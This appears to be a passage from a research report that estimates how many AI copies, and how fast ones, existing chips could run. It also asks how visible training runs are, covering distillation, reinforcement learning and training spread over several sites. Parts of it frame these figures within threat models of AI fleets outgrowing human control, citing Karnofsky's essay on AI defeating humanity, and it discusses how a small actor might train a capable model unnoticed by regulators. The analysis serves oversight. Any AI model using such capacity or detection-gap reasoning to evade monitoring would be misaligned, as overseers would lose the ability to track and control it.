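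In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could run at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed, on chips from the American company Cerebras. Only selected customers had access at first. According to Cerebras (2026), the model has the same weights and numerical precision as the ordinary version, so the extra speed does not come from shrinking it.

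In October, Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet announced a service with a target speed of up to 3,000 tokens per second. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the service already runs for some private customers and that Gimlet plans 100 MW of Cerebras hardware. Smaller models reach such speeds more easily than large ones.

Prices are a poor guide to compute here too. Anthropic's premium for fast mode fell from six times to two while the advertised speed gain stayed the same. Xie and colleagues believed that the original fast mode was Anthropic's most profitable product, which suggests that much of the premium was profit. Cerebras told VentureBeat (*Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*, 2026) that it charges about as much per token as the middle to upper range of ordinary providers, although it is many times faster. Prices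 therefore depend on competition and on how much customers will pay to avoid waiting, as well as on the number of chips.

How these speeds compare with human thought depends on how human thinking speed is defined. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which puts a person at 10 words per second. On that scale, 750 tokens per second is about 56 times human speed, and Bostrom's example of 10,000 times human speed would take about 130,000 tokens per second. Cerebras promises up to 10,000 tokens per second for a machine due in 2027 (ServeTheHome, 2026), which would be about 750 times human speed. These ratios are only a rough guide, because a model may need more or fewer words than a person to reach the same conclusion.

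### Faster tokens and faster work

When a model writes 14 times faster, its work speeds up by a smaller factor. In Cerebras's tests, the ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed a sample of professional tasks from the GDPval test 5.6 times faster than the standard version. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, it was 6.9 times faster. Cerebras was testing its own product, so these results are unlikely to understate the benefit.

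The likely reason is that, besides writing, an agent reads documents, runs programs, searches the web and waits for the results. Anthropic similarly notes that its fast mode speeds up the writing but doesn't shorten the wait for the first token.

The gap gives an estimate of how much time goes on things other than writing. If the writing really ran 14 times faster and nothing else changed, writing must have taken about 88% of the original time for the professional tasks to finish 5.6 times faster. The other 12% would remain, so even instant writing would make these tasks only about nine times faster. For the exam questions, the limit would be about 13 times. If the model averaged less than its advertised speed, both limits would be somewhat higher.

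Owners can raise this ceiling by also speeding up the tools, for example by running tests on faster computers. They can do little about a laboratory experiment that takes a week or a person who answers emails the next morning. OpenAI's researchers report that they used to start a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning, and that the ultrafast mode now lets them get through several rounds in a working day. That works only if the experiments are short. Faster thinking therefore helps most in work that is almost entirely thinking, such as mathematics, where the speed advantage could come close to the full increase in tokens per second.

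### The hardware behind a very fast model

Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of chips. Cerebras keeps the wafer whole and uses it as one chip about the size of a dinner plate. The chip has 44 GB of memory next to its 900,000 small processors and can read from that memory at 21,000 TB per second, over 6,000 times as fast as an H100.

But each wafer's 44 GB is very little for a large model, and the connections between wafers are slow. Cerebras therefore gives each wafer a few complete layers. A token passes through the first wafer's layers, then the second's, and so on, and only a small set of intermediate results crosses between wafers. A model on 20 wafers needs about 20 crossings per token, whereas the chips in Erdil's example had to combine results 320 times per token. At about 5 microseconds each, the 20 crossings take 0.1 milliseconds, which is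 a tenth of the time per token at 1,000 tokens per second.

The best public example is Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights. In May 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, 6.7 times as fast as the next-best cloud provider. Cerebras keeps the weights at their original 4 bits each, so the weights alone take up about 0.5 TB and need about 12 wafers. At 8 bits, they would take up 1 TB and need 23. VentureBeat reports that the cluster has about 20 systems with one wafer each, which leaves some memory for the users' text.

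Xie and colleagues put the power of one wafer at 25 kW in May. In August, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, gave 23 kW for the whole system, a model called the CS-3. This gives the following totals, before cooling:

| Number of systems | Basis | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Weights only, at 4 bits | 280–300 kW |
| 20 | Reported cluster | 460–500 kW |
| 23 | Weights only, at 8 bits | 530–575 kW |

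Converting to H100-equivalents works poorly here because it counts only arithmetic speed, while the customer is paying for fast memory. Each wafer can do roughly 12.5 to 15.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, depending on the estimate, so 20 wafers count as 250 to 310 H100-equivalents. At 1 kW per H100-equivalent, they would draw 250 to 310 kW, well below the reported power.

Half a megawatt is a lot of power for one copy, but a cluster like this would normally run more than one. While one copy's token is in the tenth wafer, the other wafers can work on tokens for other copies. Keeping all 20 wafers busy takes at least 20 copies, and each still runs at full speed.

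Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs at least 20 wafers, and that 40 wafers could serve 256 requests at once, would cost over $20 million and would draw about 1 MW. That is about 4 kW per copy. The eight-chip H200 server described earlier could run about 340 slower copies on 8 kW, or 24 watts each. If the fast copies wrote 1,000 tokens per second and the slow ones 60, each fast copy would be 17 times as fast but use about 165 times as much power. Each token would therefore take about ten times as much energy.

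The next version of the hardware, the CS-4, was announced in August. It doubles the speed by running the same wafer at twice the clock speed, which takes about twice the power. Xie and colleagues estimate that a rack of three wafers draws 125 to 135 kW, and The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* cites 120 to 140 kW. Twenty wafers would fill seven racks and draw up to about 1 MW.

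Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second on leading models. However, their figure for the CS-3 is 2,000, which is about twice what it has achieved on Kimi K2.6 and more than twice the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the CS-4, 2,000 may therefore be more realistic. Cerebras claims more than 1,000 tokens per second for models with over 10 trillion weights, but it extrapolated this figure from internal tests.

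One server drawing 20 kW or less can therefore run a single copy at about 500 tokens per second. Running a model of similar size at 1,000 tokens per second has so far taken about 500 kW. Nobody has yet shown how much hardware a large model would need to reach 10,000 tokens per second, the speed promised for 2027.

### Trading copies for speed

The owner of a large data centre can use the same chips to run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. Dean considers an example with 1,000 hypothetical chips of a kind a leading AI company might have in 2027. Together they have the arithmetic capacity of 100,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200,000. They run a model with 10 trillion weights, which takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per weight.

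To get as many copies as possible, the owner puts a complete model on every chip. Each chip has 17.8 TB of memory. The weights and some other uses leave 11 TB for the copies' text, enough for 440 copies. In each pass the chip reads the weights and all that text, about 16 TB. It can read 720 TB per second, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

To get speed, the owner spreads each model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on those chips. With much less text to read, each pass reads only 5.3 TB, and the ten chips share the reading. Each copy then writes 1,350 tokens per second.

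| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per model | 1 | 10 |
| Copies per model | 440 | 10 |
| Copies in total | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second in total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

Speed rises 30 times, the number of copies falls 440 times, and total output falls about 15 times.

Dean's example probably understates how much output is lost for speed, because it assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay. His model has 250 layers. With Erdil's figures of four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per step, the ten chips would spend 4.3 milliseconds per token on communication and only 0.7 milliseconds on reading. They would generate about 200 tokens per second instead of 1,350, and the owner would give up 99% of the total output for a fourfold gain in speed. Better connections and speculative decoding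 would recover some of the difference. Measurements by Shan and colleagues, in which a tenfold gain in speed cut total output thirtyfold, also suggest a worse trade than Dean's.

Operators of general-purpose AI chips can choose between more copies and faster ones through software. Shan and colleagues report that the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai built fast services on clusters they already had, and that an operator can move chips between fast and slow work from hour to hour as demand changes. Dean's 1,000 chips would count as 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 100 MW under the 1 kW rule, whether they ran 440,000 copies or 1,000.

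## How much compute does a large fleet of copies need?

Dean's 1,000 chips could run 440,000 copies, but that figure counts streams of text, and each stream may do a lot of work or very little. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", where one digital worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day. Epoch called the calculation speculative and gave a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million.

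### How many tokens OpenAI could produce

Epoch started from press reports about OpenAI's computing budget, which suggested a total of 1.1 million H100-equivalents. About 44% of them, or 480,000, ran models for users, and the rest did training and experiments. Epoch assumed that the chips reached 5% to 30% of their peak speed and estimated that they performed about 10^25 FLOP a day.

Epoch guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had 50 to 300 billion active weights, so each token would take 1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP. Dividing the daily compute by this figure gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

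Epoch also estimated the total from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which is 16 trillion tokens at an assumed 4,000 tokens per message. Epoch added a quarter for businesses that use the model through their own software, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reported about 35 trillion for its own models in July 2025, so Epoch's estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

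### Turning tokens into working days

Epoch used two conversions, which give very different results. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words per minute (Dean's figure of 10 words per second is about 60% faster). At that rate, a person thinks 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would match eight hours of thinking by 80 million people. This conversion treats one GPT-5 token as equivalent to one token of human thought, which could make the estimate too high or too low. Epoch notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need.

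The second conversion uses software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on the time a person would need. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a person's eight-hour workday would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

| Conversion | Tokens per working day | Digital workers from 19 trillion tokens |
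|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Epoch's combined median | 2.7 million (implied) | 7 million |

The METR conversion is better for estimating a workforce because it measures finished work, but it covers only software tasks that GPT-5 could do.

Seven million digital workers could not do the jobs of seven million people, because most jobs include tasks that the AI can't do at all, however many copies are running. Epoch's figure is an estimate of how much work OpenAI's chips could do on the tasks the model can handle.

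An older method divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day, then 10^25 FLOP would support only about 100,000 workers for a day. Epoch says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger.

The brain-based method estimates all the arithmetic a brain does, including the arithmetic for seeing, moving and sleeping, while Epoch's method estimates only what a language model needs to do the same task. At 2.7 million tokens a day and about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, Epoch's median digital worker uses 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP a day, about a sixtieth of the brain's daily total. A factor of three comes from counting the brain for 24 hours and the worker for eight. The rest of the gap suggests either that models do these tasks with less computation than brains do,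 or that 10^15 FLOP/s is too high for the brain, a rate nobody has measured well.

### Digital workers per chip

Dividing 7 million digital workers by 480,000 H100-equivalents gives about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. The ends of Epoch's range give roughly 1 and 600, which slightly overstates the spread because part of Epoch's range comes from uncertainty about the number of chips. At 1 kW per H100-equivalent, a digital worker draws about 67 watts.

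| Digital workers | H100-equivalents at 15 each | Range (600 to 1 each) | Power at 15 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 | 2–1,000 | 67 kW |
| 10,000 (about the staff of all the frontier AI companies) | 670 | 17–10,000 | 0.67 MW |
| 2.1 million (the world's largest employer) | 140,000 | 3,500–2.1 million | 140 MW |
| 100 million | 6.7 million | 170,000–100 million | 6.7 GW |

The staff numbers come from Epoch. If AI could do everything those 10,000 people do, running 10,000 copies would take fewer than a thousand chips on the central estimate. A collective advantage in one narrow field therefore needs far less hardware than one across the whole economy.

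A copy running at 60 tokens per second writes 5.2 million tokens in 24 hours, which counts as about two digital workers. Epoch's figures imply that each H100-equivalent produces about 460 tokens per second, enough for seven or eight such copies.

The conversion factor also depends on the model. An eight-chip server running DeepSeek-V4-Pro could produce about 2,500 tokens per second per H100-equivalent, over five times Epoch's figure. The chips do about the same amount of useful arithmetic in both cases, so the difference comes from V4-Pro needing only about 10^11 FLOP per token. If V4-Pro could do the same tasks with the same number of tokens, the factor would be about 80 digital workers per H100-equivalent. Agents that reread long documents use more tokens, which lowers the factor. If a day's work took 10 million tokens, each H100-equivalent would support only four digital workers.

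### What the AI companies have now

OpenAI's holdings have grown since that estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five companies at the end of 2025, based on financial filings, analysts' estimates and the companies' disclosures about power. The last column below applies the factor of 15, on the assumption that every chip runs copies.

| Company or division | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Digital workers at 15 each |
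|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 26 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 24 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 18 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 15 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 9 million |

OpenAI's figure is among the most certain because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. That is 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent, close to the rule of 1 kW. The figures for Google and Meta are less certain because Epoch had to guess how each parent company divides its chips between its AI lab and other uses.

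No company uses all its chips to run models. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between running models and research, including training. Half of 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 870,000, which could run about 13 million digital workers. With 1 to 600 workers per chip, the range is 870,000 to about 520 million workers.

These holdings are probably already out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Allowing for more efficient chips, Epoch infers another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing power. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100-equivalents, enough to run about 100 million digital workers if it used them all for that purpose.

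Much of the world's capacity belongs to neither company. Manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that about 16 million of these were running. The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the chips in operation. Smaller AI companies, open models, recommendation systems and many other uses account for the other 10 million or so, and some of these chips could host a large fleet too.

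### Running a fleet on the chips that trained the model

Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so people have argued that the developer of the first human-level AI would be able to run an enormous number of copies as soon as training ended. Holden Karnofsky gave an early version of this argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP/s. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compared that many copies to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

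He adapted both numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that used biological comparisons to estimate the compute needed for human-level AI. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036. All 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would need about five years at 40% utilisation to perform the 10^30 FLOP in the training figure.

Suppose instead that a frontier model takes 10^27 FLOP to train. At 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per digital worker per day, the same compute could run one digital worker for 700 million days, or about 2 million digital workers for a year. Given the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate, the number could be from about 100,000 to 80 million. The fleet is only about 150 times smaller than Karnofsky's, although the training run is 1,000 times smaller, because Epoch estimates that a digital worker needs less compute than he assumed.

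The argument can be made more simply by counting chips. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, much of Anthropic's total. At 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent, the site could support 7.5 million workers, with a range of 500,000 to 300 million. Colossus 1 in Memphis, which xAI built and has agreed to rent to Anthropic, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and could support 4.5 million.

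Dario Amodei's claim about "millions" of copies is therefore reasonable for a single large site. His more recent version of the claim, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that each copy could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. On Epoch's measure of thinking speed, that is about 84 to 840 tokens per second. At the output per chip that Epoch's figures imply, Rainier could run 2.7 million copies at the lower speed but only 270,000 at the higher one. The actual number at the higher speed would be smaller, because fast copies use chips less efficiently. A million copies at 100 times human speed would need at least 1.8 million H100-equivalents, about as many as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

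The argument depends on the chips being available once training ends. A company that rented them for one training run would have to pay again to run the copies. Even a company with a long lease usually wants the chips to train its next model and serve customers with the current one. Karnofsky answered that human-level copies could earn the money to rent more hardware. A more basic answer is that companies no longer need to wait for training to finish, since OpenAI already uses about half its compute to run models. Ord's objection still applies, though, because a hundredfold increase in thinking per task would cut Rainier's 7.5 million workers to 75,000.

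### Fleets that have done real work

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced one of the few large-fleet results with enough published detail to estimate how much compute the fleet used. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system beside a repeating pattern of DNA. However, a Copenhagen biologist says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

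If all 950 agents had written 60 tokens per second throughout, they would have produced 57,000 tokens per second. At 460 tokens per second for each H100-equivalent, that would take about 125 H100-equivalents, drawing about 125 kW.

The real number was probably much lower. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, cites Anthropic's preprint, in which 949 agent sessions used 215.6 million tokens over 21.5 hours. That is an average of 2,800 tokens per second, which would take about six H100-equivalents. Each session used about 227,000 tokens, which take roughly an hour to write at 60 tokens per second. So on average about 46 agents would have been writing at any moment, while the others had finished, had not started or were waiting for a database search.

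The estimate of six H100-equivalents is uncertain. Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos 5, may need more arithmetic per token than GPT-5, and its weights may not fit on one server. But if the token count includes text that the agents read, the work took less chip time, because chips can process many input tokens at once. A few servers is a reasonable guess. At Epoch's median, 215.6 million tokens amount to about 80 working days, or roughly what 80 people could do in a day, assuming people could do the work at all.

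OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort was much larger. Its 10,000 agents together averaged about 410,000 tokens per second. At the same output per chip, they would have needed about 900 H100-equivalents and 0.9 MW. A cost of $2 million would imply about 11,000 H100s running for the full 88 hours, which is still less than 1% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### Why twice the copies do less than twice the work

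The hardware needed grows in proportion to the number of copies, but useful output usually grows more slowly, partly because copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. If 1,000 agents each pick one of 1,000 leads at random, they investigate only 632 different leads on average, and the rest of their effort goes into repeats. If the agents share preferences, they cover even fewer.

A coordinator can hand out the leads, but then the agents have to communicate. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 8 agents have 28 pairs and 950 have about 450,000. The cost is easy to see in a debate, where every agent reads all the others' previous answers before giving a new one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for how many independent attempts would use the same number of tokens:

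**equivalent attempts = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r**

If the answer makes up half the tokens in one attempt, five agents debating for two rounds use the same number of tokens as 20 independent attempts, and a hundred agents use the same number as 5,150. Reading a token takes less compute than writing one, so the difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens, but it still grows with the square of the number of agents.

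Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on building web applications such as an online shop. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight agents, which Wu and colleagues call the efficient size, and then rose. But total tokens for the same application kept rising as the team grew, so larger teams used more compute. The study's efficiency measure also doesn't account for whether larger teams built better software.

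Finally, some steps have to happen in order. If a fraction s of the work can't be divided and n copies share the rest perfectly, they finish sooner than one copy by this factor:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)**

If 10% of the work must be done in sequence (s = 10%), ten copies finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred 9.2 times and a thousand 9.9 times. The last 900 copies need nine times as much hardware as the first hundred but add little speed.

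### Teams against single agents at equal compute

A fair test gives one agent as much compute as the whole team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One kind worked separately and pooled its results, one had a leader, one held discussions among equals and one combined a leader with discussion. All had the same tools and instructions, and the single agent got more rounds of reasoning to compensate for working alone. Across 260 combinations of model, team and test, the teams' average gain was −0.3%, but the average hides very large differences between tasks. These are the scores on four of the six tests:

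| Test | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did any necessary work.

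Kim and colleagues also found that using a team helped less, or hurt performance, when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Teams used 58% to 515% more tokens than single agents, depending on the team's organisation, and more than one agent worked on 41% to 50% of the subtasks. These teams had at most four members, so the results are weak evidence about fleets of thousands.

The compute may not have been equal either. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of rounds and the average token budget but did not enforce a limit on each task. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns, while teams with a leader averaged 27.7. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra compute. The losses in Minecraft are more convincing, since extra turns should have helped the teams.

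Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checked whether nine published studies compare teams of agents fairly with single agents. Many give the single agent only one attempt, when the same compute would allow several attempts and a majority vote. Of 123 comparisons in which the team beat a single attempt, 53 showed no advantage over a vote among several attempts. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than opponents that used voting or had a matched budget. In one of the studies, a single attempt scored 67.0%, five agents debating scored 71.5%, and a simple vote among five separate attempts scored 74.7%. The debate included those five attempts as its first round, so the discussion that followed made the answers worse.

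Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found a similar result with three model families. When both used the same number of thinking tokens, one agent matched or beat a team on questions that require several linked facts. They argue that passing information between agents can lose some of it but can't add any. They expect teams to become competitive when one agent can no longer use everything in its context well, which is more likely on a very large project than on an exam question.

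Most of these tests involve several agents working on one problem. A fleet does much better when each copy has its own problem, as in OpenAI's October mathematics results. Doubling such a fleet nearly doubles its output until the promising problems run out. For a joint project, the conversion factor of 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent should be lower. Kim and colleagues' teams with a leader used 285% more tokens than a single agent, which would reduce the factor to about four.

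## How visible is the training that a more capable model needs?

One server may be enough to run a copy of a very capable model, but training the model has usually taken far more hardware. The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and, in a separate analysis, that it used 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million. That would mean running 100,000 H100s for three and a half months at an average of 126 MW, or 200,000 for seven weeks at about 250 MW. Either way, the average is slightly more than 1 kW per chip, presumably because it includes cooling.

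Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. A run of that size would occupy a million H100s, drawing about 1 GW, for nearly five months at 40% utilisation.

Some of the best models of 2026 took much less compute to train. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP, and often far less. His statement appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's disclosures. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that, according to McCandlish, the figure covers both pre-training and the later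 stages of training.

Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. In a comment under that post, Vladimir Nesov points out that they could have used more compute. His guesses, made from outside the company, are 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for its planned successor. The guess for Fable 5 is below Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a weaker model released about a year earlier.

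At 40% utilisation, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days. A real run would use fewer chips for longer, but would still use a small part of the company's yearly compute.

### What a modest cluster can train

The time a training run takes is easy to estimate:

**running time in seconds = training FLOP ÷ (chips × 10^15 × utilisation)**

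The table uses 40% utilisation, 1 kW per H100-equivalent and a price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Training compute | 1,000 chips (1 MW) | 10,000 chips (10 MW) | 100,000 chips (100 MW) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | $140 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days | $690 million |

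Utilisation moderately affects how long training takes. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%. Epoch's estimate of chip-hours for Grok 4 implies 56%, which is why its cost is lower than the one in the table. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can roughly halve the time, because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast.

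A developer with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months is a poor use of money, since a developer who started later, with better chips and methods, would catch up. In nine months, 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation perform 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. So if McCandlish's figure is right, a 10 MW cluster could carry out a training run as large as those behind most of the 2026 Claude models.

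Pre-training a model with 49 billion active weights, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has, would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could do in less than a month. This rough estimate assumes 30 trillion tokens of training text, a realistic amount, and about six operations per active weight for each token, three times as many as running the model takes.

A cluster that can repeat a training run may not have enough compute to also run the experiments that showed how to do it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Someone with 10,000 chips would therefore need to get the methods from publications, former employees or spies, or else spend much of the cluster's time on research.

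### Better algorithms

"Effective compute" is the usual way to describe progress in training methods. Epoch AI explains it as actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method produces the same ability with a third of the compute, 10^25 FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one.

The standard estimate, based on models up to 2023, is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. More recent estimates vary widely, reaching 60-fold a year for a follower who only has to match what a leader has already done. The compute needed for a training run that now takes 10^26 FLOP would fall to 10^25 in 2.1 years at the threefold rate, one year at tenfold, and less than seven months at 60-fold.

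Progress may have sped up in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their models' pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. 机器之心 reports an analysis by METR, which found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since the beginning of the year. We can't work out from the loss figures alone how much compute a follower would save, because a general index of ability did not accelerate nearly as much and bigger training runs also reduce loss. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that gains in efficiency explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 tripled effective compute. If so, Anthropic could now train a model as good as Fable 5 with 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26.

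Small clusters may benefit less than these averages suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. At 10^15 FLOP, switching to the transformer helped as much as using about six times as much compute, and at 10^17 FLOP, about 28 times as much. Extrapolating to the size of the first transformers in 2017 gives 91 times. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some innovations make small training runs perform worse.

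This should somewhat reassure a regulator worried about someone with a few dozen chips. It is less reassuring about someone with 10,000 chips, because a training run of 10^25 FLOP is large enough that many of the methods developed for frontier models should work well.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model can learn from worked solutions instead of finding the same patterns in ordinary text. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, prepared with its reasoning model R1, to improve several smaller open models. If each example had 10,000 tokens, one pass through the data with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A server with eight H100s could do that in less than a week.

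The student's training compute leaves out most of the compute behind its ability, because it doesn't count the teacher's training. A small model can't copy an ability until a large model has acquired it, so distillation doesn't hide the first model to reach a new level, but it makes the second and third much harder to notice. Distillation may also explain some of the low figures for Claude. Nesov speculates that Anthropic partly distilled Opus 4.8 from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the compute for Opus would understate what it took to produce Opus from scratch.

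In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Most of the compute goes into generating attempts, so this stage consists largely of running the model and is harder to recognise as training from measurements inside a data centre. It also needs less communication between machines, because separate servers can generate attempts and receive new weights from time to time.

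Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons before it answers. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 179 on the same index.

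Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the reasoning training for o1, the model before o3, probably took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. A regulator who tracked only total training compute would see it rise by less than a tenth and miss most of the change in ability. If an open model's pre-training took 10^25 FLOP, another developer with 1,000 H100s at 25% utilisation could do a further 10% in reinforcement learning in 46 days.

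Developers have since used much more compute for this stage. Epoch found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This growth has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of total training compute. A frontier developer's total is then a fairer measure of its effort, but a smaller group can still gain a lot by applying a little reinforcement learning to a model that someone else has trained.

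### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also divide one training run among several data centres. In the standard method, each group of chips processes different text, and after every step all the groups combine their changes to the weights, which requires very fast connections. For a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights, the changes total 200 GB and take 160 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. If the computation in each step takes ten seconds, the chips will spend almost all their time waiting.

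Newer methods let each site take hundreds of training steps alone before the sites combine results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites in this example would compute for 83 minutes and then wait less than three minutes. Slight differences between the sites' results can make the model somewhat worse, and the developer has to cope with machines that fail or fall behind.

Public examples of training across distant sites are much smaller than frontier runs. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. The run shows that such training works over ordinary long-distance connections, but it is weak evidence that someone could secretly train a frontier model this way.

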